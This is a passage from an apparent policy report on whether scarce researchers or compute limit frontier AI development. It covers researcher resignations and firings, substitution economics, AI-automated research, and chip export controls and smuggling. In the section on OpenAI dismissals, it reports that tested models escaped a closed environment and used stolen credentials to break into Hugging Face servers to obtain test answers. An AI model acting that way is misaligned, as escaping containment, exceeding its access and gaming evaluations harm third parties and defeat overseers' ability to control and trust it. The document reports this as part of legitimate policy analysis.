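Coxon's resignation drew wide attention but has not produced a concession of that kind. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what their developers intend) at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In *I Agree With Jacob*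 (2026), paddo points out that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", then published a plan to keep building.

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried about what the pressure would lead it to do later. Anthropic would therefore have found it hard to settle his complaint by changing a single practice, even if it had badly wanted to keep him.

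Coxon may have more influence through politics than he had as an Anthropic employee. Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed his concerns and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports that Coxon was still arguing for a slowdown in November, when he spoke with the political scientist Rob Reich at Stanford. This kind of influence depends little on whether Anthropic can find another pretraining researcher.

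### The three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment. The models had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and get the answers to a test. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed both of them, along with Jasmine Wang, who helped lead its work on written arguments that a model is safe.

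OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific violations or link them to METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

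The researchers gave a different account in their open letter of 8 October. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter's explanation is that the investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was writing the rules as it went.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, so that people can still check what the models are doing. He says that senior people knew about this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting and failed to remove when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press about new models that would be harder to monitor.

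Each side has an interest in having its version believed, and outsiders cannot check either without the evidence. The accounts may also be partly compatible, because a researcher could break a rule on confidential information while doing what she thought her safety job required, especially if the rule was new. Employers often have legal reasons not to discuss a dismissal in detail, but OpenAI's silence leaves its remaining staff unsure what they can tell an outside evaluator.

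Whichever account is closer to the truth, OpenAI was willing to lose three safety researchers publicly at a time when it wanted to look careful. That is evidence against the idea that scarce skills protect anyone who presses for safety. The evidence is weaker for researchers who build models, because OpenAI might have treated a leading pretraining researcher more gently for the same conduct.

Wang urged employees to take a stand, warning that others who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set clear rules for such work, keep its models monitorable and honour Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Altman made that promise four days after Coxon resigned. Coxon's warning may have contributed to it, as may the break-in at Hugging Face, which had already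 brought METR into the company. If OpenAI keeps the promise, outside evaluators will be able to raise some of the concerns that employees are now afraid to raise.

### Whether the dangerous work moves to a rival

A researcher who threatens to join a competitor worries her employer more than one who threatens to retire. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, with 100 researchers and a ten-month project, has one rival of the same size that started at the same time. If ten of the developer's researchers quit the industry and it can't replace them, its model arrives 1.1 months late. If they join the rival instead, the rival's model also arrives 0.9 months early, so the developer falls two months behind, or one month behind if only five researchers move.

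If the researchers carry out their threat to join a rival, though, the first of the two new models arrives sooner than it would have if everyone had stayed. The danger depends on how careful the rival is compared with their old employer. A more careful rival can use its lead for testing, but if the rival is less careful, the researchers have helped the company more likely to neglect safety.

The founding of Anthropic is the most important real case. According to AP, its founders quit OpenAI to start the company in 2021, and it has since presented itself as the more safety-minded developer. At first it seemed to slow the race a little. Anthropic says it had a working version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 but held off releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. But Anthropic now has some of the best models in the world and competes with OpenAI as hard as anyone does.

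If Gan's race model is roughly right, going from two racing developers to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. For Anthropic's founding to have made the world safer in that model, its research and example would have to undo that whole increase. They may have undone some of it, because other developers can use its published safety methods and safety-minded researchers have somewhere else to work. If the founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more careful, or they might have lost the argument there and helped it go faster. Whether the founding made the world safer therefore depends heavily on how fast OpenAI would have gone with less competition, which nobody can test.

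When researchers can move to a more careful employer, they also sort themselves by their views. Suppose developers A and B have 100 researchers each, and 40 at each company want more caution. If 30 of B's 40 move to A, the cautious make up 54% of A's staff and only 14% of B's. In either of the cases below, B's managers hear fewer objections. If talent is the limit, B also slows down, and its ten-month model takes about fourteen months. If compute is the limit, B hires 30 replacements and continues at its old speed. Leaving a careless employer for a careful one is therefore much more useful if talent is scarce.

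Early in 2026, employees at Google and OpenAI tried to stop their companies from taking on work that Anthropic had refused. The Pentagon had demanded wider use of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", hundreds of employees asked their companies to hold to the same limits, arguing that the government was relying on each company's fear that the other would give in.

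OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said it contained equivalent limits, though critics doubted this. If he was right, the letter's signatories got much of what they wanted. But OpenAI still took work from a competitor that was in trouble for refusing, which the signatories had hoped to prevent. Later in the year, according to Curi, researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's efforts to make a deal with the Pentagon.

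"Pacing the Frontier" was partly an attempt to get around the same problem. Experts told Nolan that no developer can credibly slow down alone, so the companies want neutral, government-backed rules that bind them all at once and let outsiders verify compliance. Balesni's work on monitorability had a similar aim on a smaller scale, since a developer that gives up a more powerful but less readable design loses less if its competitors give it up too.

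Employees are well placed to help with such agreements because they have friends and former colleagues at the other developers, and staff at several companies could make the same demand at the same time. If researchers at A, B and C all ask for a month of extra testing and all three agree, no company's lead changes. But workers at a Chinese developer might not be free to join, and the dismissals at OpenAI may make people elsewhere more nervous about discussing safety with a competitor's staff.

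### Whether employees should have this power

Some officials in Washington already resent researchers' influence. They complained to Curi that AI companies oppose a proposal one moment and support it the next. One person close to the administration said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. Any deal the companies make with the government, each other or other countries may now also have to satisfy their leading scientists.

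One objection to researchers having this power is that nobody elected them and voters can't remove them. They are also much richer than most people and often own shares in the companies they want to influence. The objection grows stronger as talent gets scarcer. If ten people could delay a model that a government wanted for defence, they would have close to a veto over a decision that belongs to the public.

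Defenders of the researchers can reply that nobody elected Altman, Amodei or their investors either. Taking power from employees would leave it with executives, who face even stronger pressure to win the race. Researchers also see some dangers before anyone else, and anyone in a free country may refuse to do work they think is wrong. Many researchers are asking for less private power. Coxon objected to private companies making these decisions alone, and the three researchers dismissed from OpenAI wanted independent auditors inside the company.

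The reply is convincing when a researcher quits, warns the public or demands that outsiders be able to inspect a model, because elected governments and everyone else then have better information for deciding what to do. It is less convincing when a group threatens to stop all work unless its employer abandons a lawful contract that an elected government wants. Even then, the government can look for another supplier or change the law. But it has fewer ways to get around the researchers' objections when progress depends on a few hundred people, because researchers at the other suppliers may object too.

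## How far compute and AI systems can replace researchers

A developer that loses a researcher could, instead of hiring a new one, buy more chips and run more experiments, or let AI systems do part of the research. How much this helps depends on how easily compute can replace people.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists call this ease the elasticity of substitution and write it as σ. They often use a production function in which σ stays the same whatever the mix of inputs:

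Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is research output, K is research compute, L is research labour and a is the weight on compute. If σ is infinite, the inputs are perfect substitutes, and a developer can always make up for a missing researcher with more chips. If σ is 0, the developer needs compute and labour in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Y = K^a × L^(1 − a), an intermediate case.

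Suppose a developer starts with one unit of each input and the weights are equal, so its output is 1. It doubles its compute without hiring anyone. If the inputs are perfect substitutes, output rises to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. In the intermediate case, it rises to 2^0.5, or about 1.41. If the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, it stays at 1 because the researchers have no time to use the extra chips.

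| Elasticity (σ) | Output if compute doubles | Output if compute rises a hundredfold | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1.5 | 50.5 | no limit |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling compute gives fairly similar results in the first three rows, but increasing it a hundredfold gives very different ones. With an elasticity of 0.5, a developer could buy every chip in the world and still not quite double its output. Because the weights are equal, the same figures apply if the developer keeps its compute fixed and multiplies its research labour instead, for example by using AI researchers.

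A low elasticity means that plenty of one input does little to relieve a shortage of the other, but we can't tell from the elasticity which input is scarce. Take a developer with four units of compute, one unit of labour and an elasticity of 0.5. Its output would rise by about 2% with 10% more compute and by about 8% with 10% more labour, so it is short of labour. If it had four units of labour and one of compute, it would be short of compute.

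### Two estimates that disagree

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity, σ, from how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted towards compute as it became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. When the price of compute halves relative to wages, a developer that wants to keep its costs down will use about six times as much compute per employee if σ is 2.58, and the same amount if σ is 0.

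Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 when they treated raw compute as the input, which would make compute and people easy to swap. But researchers may need to test ideas on models close in size to the newest ones, and those models keep growing. So Whitfill and Wu also ran the analysis using the number of near-frontier experiments a developer can afford. If chips become half as expensive but the newest model needs ten times as much compute, each experiment costs five times as much. This analysis gave an estimate of −0.10. In theory, the elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that compute and people are needed in fixed proportions.

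The disagreement is mainly about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that they often can. The number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen a lot over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. If these experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but Forethought sees no sign that it did.

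Neither estimate is strong evidence, since both rest on 27 yearly observations and a good deal of guesswork. Whitfill and Wu had a report of how much compute OpenAI used for research in 2024, and assumed that every developer had used the same fraction, a third of its training compute, in every year. This assumption is a particular problem for the estimate based on experiments. Once the analysis accounts for training compute, research compute has no variation of its own left, so the result depends entirely on changes in headcount, wages and chip prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that it "could be badly wrong". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a later paper they wrote with seven other economists, calls the findings inconclusive.

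Estimates from other industries don't settle the matter either. Forethought cites an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights on the two inputs, the same value in AI research would cap progress at five or six times its present speed, however many AI researchers a developer added. But studies of factories usually cover periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas in AI research the ratio of labour to compute could change by a factor of a thousand. Factories also have no equivalent of trying an idea on a smaller model first. Forethought's own guess for AI research is between about 0.83 and 1, which puts the cap at thirtyfold or higher.

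### What headcounts cannot show

Whitfill and Wu used total headcounts, which include sales and operations staff, and treated all labour as equal in quality. We could therefore learn little from even a perfect estimate of this kind about whether frontier progress depends on a few hundred people.

Suppose two developers each have 1,000 employees, the same chips and the same average wage. At one, ten people make every important decision, while at the other everyone contributes equally. The analysis would give both the same elasticity because their headcounts, wages and compute match. If ten beginners replaced the ten decision-makers, the headcount would not change. Compute might also substitute well for engineers who tune existing methods but very poorly for people who decide which methods to try.

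Scarce compute may make the best researchers more valuable. The superstar in Epoch AI's example was worth so much partly because the developer could run only ten large experiments at a time. The compute-limited case depends on competent researchers being replaceable, and a shortage of chips alone does not make them so.

Forethought reports a small survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. The median guess was six times. In the intermediate case with equal weights, output grows with the square root of labour, so a sixfold gain would require 36 times as much labour, and a top researcher would do the work of 36 median ones. That would strongly support the talent-limited case, but it rests on eight guesses from people who may overrate their best colleagues.

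Better evidence would have to come from the developers. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish staff numbers by seniority, counting researchers and engineers separately. They also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, and both. To learn how much progress depends on a few hundred researchers, one would also want to ask managers how much progress they would lose without their best thirty people.

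### Where past efficiency gains came from

Developers now need far less compute to reach a given level of performance than they did in 2012. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold improvement by 2023, apparently due to research rather than more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the ideas responsible.

In one study, researchers trained small models with and without various improvements and found that most of the improvements saved little compute. All those they tested together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. The big exception was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM. Its advantage grew with scale. In their experiments, the Transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance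 and about 1/29 to reach a higher one.

The other large gain came from Chinchilla, a 2022 finding about how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more training data. It too mattered more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets and could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The move to Transformers contributed a factor of 352 and Chinchilla a factor of 3.7. Together these multiply to about 1,300, which leaves a factor of 2.6 for everything else. On a logarithmic scale, the two innovations account for 88% of the gain.

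A developer that had adopted both ideas but never bought more chips would have gained much less from them. So some of the efficiency gains that look like ingenuity came from spending more on compute. How much is uncertain, because the largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the extrapolation to 2023 covers an enormous range. The study also leaves out most improvements in training data.

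An obvious objection is that people still had to find the two innovations. Eight researchers wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, including Noam Shazeer, whom OpenAI hired from Google in 2026. The Chinchilla paper had 22 authors. If about thirty people produced nearly nine-tenths of the gain, a few hundred seems like more than frontier progress needs.

But how hard those thirty were to replace depends on how soon someone else would have had the same ideas, which nobody knows. Both groups also published their discoveries, so their employers gained no lasting lead. The rule that Chinchilla corrected was wrong partly because it was based on work with small models, so finding the mistake took compute as well as talent.

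Another reason for caution, Cunningham and colleagues suggest, is that researchers may have found ideas that work best at large scale because they expected budgets to keep growing. If chips had been scarce, they might have looked for different ideas and found them. Cunningham and colleagues also give an extreme illustration of the opposite view, with capability written as C = min(A, T) × T. Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With A at 100 and T at 10, capability is 100. Doubling A changes nothing, whereas doubling T raises capability to 400. A developer in this position could hire every researcher on the target lists without gaining any capability until it got more chips.

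Some forecasts leave researchers out. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat compute as the only input to research. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of task that AI can complete. If OpenAI's compute grows as the company projected, AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. But they chose the assumption because it was plausible and kept the model simple. Staff and compute both grew quickly in the years they studied, so a model that includes researchers fits the past trend about as well.

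### When compute becomes labour

So far compute has meant chips for experiments and training. A developer can also use chips to run AI systems that do research, and then the line between compute and labour blurs. Whitfill and Wu write total research labour as

L = H + (A × K)/c

where H is the number of human researchers, K is the compute for running AI researchers, A is the efficiency of the algorithms and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher when A is 1. Take a developer with 300 human researchers and enough chips for 3,000 AI researchers of the same quality. If a rival hires 30 of the humans, the developer loses 10% of its human researchers but less than 1% of its research labour. If its algorithms then become twice as efficient, it can run 6,000 AI researchers on the same chips.

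The formula assumes that an AI researcher can do everything a human one can. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to models that simply add up labour, because they imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, AI can do some research tasks and only humans can do the others, and extra work on one task only partly makes up for too little work on another.

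Developers already use a lot of compute to run AI systems that do research and development work. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

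Anthropic got the figure by sorting the work into 378 kinds of task, weighting each by the staff time spent on it, and using ratings from its own models. Because of the weighting, an hour a week that a chief scientist spends deciding what the company should try next hardly counts, even if the decision determines what hundreds of people do. Claude could therefore lead most of the work by this measure while a few people still set the direction.

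METR had unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. More than half of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

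Later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's tests of public models. METR measured the length of a task by how long a skilled human would need to do it. The length of mostly software tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months, and had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled humans who had tried them.

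Models did worse where the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. Developers can train a model by trial and reward when a computer can check the answer, but it is much harder to reward the choice of a good research direction, because it may take a year to see whether the choice was good.

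AI systems' judgement is improving too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on difficult moments in real research sessions, where Claude and a human researcher each chose the next step. Claude's choice was at least as good as the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The researchers in such a test are not necessarily the best ones, and choosing the next step within a project is easier than choosing the project. Still, it would be risky for researchers to assume that humans will have better judgement than AI systems for long.

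### Whether people would hold back automated research

If AI improves the algorithms that make AI better, each improvement could speed up the next. Cunningham and colleagues call this acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster without more people or chips. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They roughly estimate that 1% more research effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, which raises a model's score by 0.065 points. The acceleration sustains itself only if that 0.065-point gain then adds at least 1% to research effort, or about 15% per point.

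The best available figure is lower, at about a 9% gain in productivity per point. Anthropic's staff have estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive, and the 9% comes from spreading that gain over the 16 points models had gained since early 2025, when AI tools gave engineers no clear benefit. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is too high, but they also think the return has been rising. A developer could therefore have doubled its pace, as METR believes Anthropic has, without reaching the point where the acceleration continues by itself.

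Tadepalli's model helps show whether researchers would be the obstacle. In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough and becomes cheap enough to run, since a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible input values, and both conditions held in 49% of them. The data are too poor to treat that share as a probability. AI took over human tasks too slowly in only about 15% of the draws, while the cost of running AI was the tighter limit in 80%.

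If that is right, the main obstacle is more likely to be AI's running costs than a shortage of people. But the result depends on using a task's length to measure its difficulty. In Tadepalli's baseline, AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work each time the task length it can handle doubles. METR's evaluation tasks suggest that people will still be needed for some kinds of judgement long after AI can do coding tasks of the same length. The model also leaves out experiments that need compute, so it can't show whether thousands of AI researchers would have to wait for chips.

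### Less bargaining power or higher pay

The researchers who told Axios that their time to earn premium pay was running out expect AI to make their skills less scarce. But Epoch AI forecasts that as research turns into managing large numbers of AI agents, people with deep research intuition and years of management experience will become more productive and even better paid. It thinks $100 million a year may not be enough to hire one of them.

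Both forecasts can be right at different stages. The table below applies Tadepalli's formula, with his baseline elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, to a developer with 300 human researchers and enough chips to run AI labour equivalent to 30,000 researchers. Output is in units of what one human researcher produces without AI.

| Share of research tasks that AI can do | Research output | Output lost if 30 researchers leave |
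|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 30 (10%) |
| Half | about 1,640 | about 156 (9.5%) |
| Nine-tenths | about 20,500 | about 740 (3.6%) |
| All | 30,300 | 30 (0.1%) |

When AI can do half of the tasks, the humans concentrate on the other half, and far more work depends on each of them. If thirty researchers leave, the research lost is then about five times what it would be without AI. When AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks, the loss is about 25 times as large as without AI. A researcher becomes one worker among 30,000 only when AI can do practically everything.

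The percentages matter more for a researcher who wants to influence the timetable. If thirty people resign from a project that would have taken ten months, they delay it by 1.1 months when AI does none of the work, 11 days when it can do nine-tenths, and a few hours when it can do everything. Researchers could therefore lose much of their leverage over safety while each still adds more to research than ever. Their pay could rise or fall in the meantime, depending on what employers are paying for. If rival developers have the same AI systems and bid only for a better chance of winning, a researcher is worth less to them when the percentage effect on a developer's speed is smaller, unless winning has become more valuable.

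The table treats all 300 researchers as equally good at the tasks that remain. If only thirty of them have the judgement to choose research directions, power will concentrate in those thirty, and losing three of them could do as much damage as losing thirty researchers does in the table. The other 270 would be competing with AI. The shortage might then narrow from a few hundred people to a few dozen before it disappears.

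Some evidence suggests that experience helps people get more out of AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool. People typically made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. But people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks, so the tool helped outsiders do work that used to require a specialist. The study covers ordinary users, and experience may matter much more when directing a frontier training run.

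Automation could also make experienced researchers scarcer for a while by removing the jobs where people gain experience. Newcomers used to learn how large models behave by running experiments for senior researchers. If AI agents run those experiments instead, a developer may save money this year but have fewer people to promote in three years.

That will matter less if AI can do the senior work by then. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario of full self-improvement in which only compute limits the pace of progress. A developer that expects to reach that stage in two years has good reason to pay heavily for researchers who could get it there sooner, but much less reason to promise them anything beyond those two years.

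## How the race would differ if compute decided it

If AI systems take over nearly all research, compute will decide the race. It may already do so, if competent researchers are easier to replace than their pay suggests. Either way, rivals would compete for different things than they would if talent were the limit, and different people could slow them down.

| | Talent-limited case | Compute-limited case |
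|---|---|---|
| What rivals bid for | Researchers | Chips, electricity and data centres |
| How an advantage spreads | Researchers change jobs and take know-how with them | Rivals make, rent or smuggle more chips |
| What spies seek | Researchers' know-how | Model weights, restricted chips and chipmaking methods |
| Which border policies matter most | Visas and exit controls | Export controls on chips and limits on renting them from abroad |
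| Who can force a change in safety practice | Researchers who might leave | Governments, and companies that supply chips |

### What rivals would buy

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune's October figures for their 2026 plans add up to as much as $740 billion: about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Some of that spending, such as on Amazon's warehouses, has little to do with AI. But paying 300 researchers $50 million each would cost $15 billion, about 2% of the $740 billion.

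If compute decided the race, hardly any star researchers would earn $50 million. A developer that was outbid for one researcher would hire another who could do the job nearly as well, and spend the savings on chips. Chipmakers and power companies would get the money that goes to star researchers when talent is scarce.

### How an advantage would spread, and what spies would want

A competitor can learn a training recipe as soon as someone who knows it resigns. An advantage in chips lasts longer because the competitor has to obtain hardware. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028,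 its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

Such a lead could make a race safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is far enough ahead can be completely safe without losing the race. But American developers buy from the same few suppliers and, as Axios notes, rely on the same cloud companies, so their leads over one another could still be short.

If compute decided the race, a spy would have little use for an AI researcher's judgement. Stolen weights would be worth more, because they would save the thief the compute for a training run. Chipmaking methods would also be worth more, and some of them are tacit knowledge too. South Korean prosecutors have pursued a former Samsung manager over an alleged leak of semiconductor technology. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026), he later led memory-chip development at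 the Chinese company CXMT. If the allegation is true, a few hundred hard-to-replace people in chip factories may matter even when compute decides the race.

### Why chips are easier to count, own, tax and block

Outsiders can use satellite images of a company's data center roofs to estimate how many chips it has. Cottier and Bye (2026) did this for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They worked out how much power each building could use from the size and number of its cooling units, and used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. Moving fans and water vapour suggested which buildings were running.

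The Horinger site had an estimated computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Still, nobody could make even this rough an estimate of how many people inside a building set the pace of research.

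Counting a whole country's compute is harder. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differed by a factor of 15. They counted building by building and found more than 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States, including data centres that do no AI work. Such a count also doesn't show how the chips are used. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses compute unless it requires data centres to check who their customers are.

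An AI developer can own chips, borrow against them and keep them when staff leave, but it can only pay for researchers' time, and in California it cannot stop those researchers from joining a competitor.

Chips are also simpler to tax than researchers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the capital cost of the data centre at $6.4 billion. A one-off 10% tax on that would raise $640 million, and Huawei could not avoid it by moving the buildings abroad. A researcher facing a steep tax on her pay could move abroad for work within months. The advantage is smaller for future data centres, since a company that expects the tax can build them elsewhere.

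Chips are easier to block than knowledge because they have to be physically moved across a border. A researcher can fly abroad with the results of forty failed experiments in her head, but smuggling a thousand servers takes lorries, a warehouse and false paperwork.

### American chip controls in 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and this year it has both loosened and tightened the rules. In January the Commerce Department began deciding licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* opposes looser controls and estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories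 could produce until at least 2028 or 2029.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that by the end of 2026 they could have remote access to the equivalent of about a million H100s, with a range of 680,000 to 1.46 million. A million would be about twelve times the capacity of Horinger and nearly as much as Colossus 2.

A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to close this route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide a significant amount of compute to companies based in China or several other countries, or to their foreign subsidiaries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement also covers a data centre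 that takes on such customers later. The threshold for a significant amount is equivalent to about 760 H100s, less than 1% of Horinger. Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States. How much compute Chinese developers lose will depend on how many licences officials grant and on whether data centres can tell who is behind a customer.

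### What smuggling shows about the controls

On 3 December Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had never acknowledged this before. He maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

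EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes prosecutions of 14 people. One alleged buyer was a property company that had never completed a property deal. In another case, people at a US warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with those of an invented brand. In the largest scheme it describes, staff from server maker Super Micro counted 2,107 servers at a customer's site in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that these were dummies and the real servers were already in China. They also say they have a recording of people using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a government inspection. A Taiwanese broker in that case has pleaded guilty, and a Super Micro co-founder has pleaded not guilty.

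In October police arrested the owner of a Californian company on suspicion of smuggling another $300 million of servers, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). That is less than 5% of what Horinger cost. Nobody knows how much smugglers have moved without getting caught.

These schemes needed shell companies, warehouses and fake servers, and left investigators much more evidence than a researcher does by remembering what worked at her last job. But the real servers still got through. Inspectors who count servers without switching them on can mistake fakes for real ones.

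Governments may also choose not to use the controls they have. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents compute to Chinese customers, and American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the treasury secretary accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.

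The Megaspeed case also raises the possibility that spies would approach people who sell chips. Lawmakers have questioned Huang about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. A congressional letter about the matter does not establish that she was an agent or obtained sensitive information.

### Who could force a change in safety practice

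If compute decided the race, researchers could still resign or refuse to work on an unsafe project, but the developer would hire replacements and keep its chips running. Employees could still warn the public, as Jacob Coxon did, but they couldn't slow the next model down by leaving.

A government could slow a developer by withholding chips. Suppose a developer's progress is proportional to its compute, and it expects to finish a model in ten months. If the government withholds a fifth of its chips, the model takes twelve and a half. The government could instead let developers have all their chips on condition that they allow a month of outside testing. No developer would lose its place in the race by complying, because the condition would apply to them all. Present export controls restrict foreign customers but don't give the government this power over American developers, who need no export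 licence to install chips at home.

Nvidia could refuse to supply a careless developer, but it would lose the sale and might lose the customer to another chipmaker. Suppliers therefore have less reason than governments to insist on safety.

Because outsiders can count large data centres, each side could check whether the other was keeping an agreement to build more slowly. Without an agreement, though, two developers that can see they have equally large data centres may both cut their safety tests short. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two teams were more likely to cause a disaster when they knew each other's capability.

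### Where the contrast is weaker than it looks

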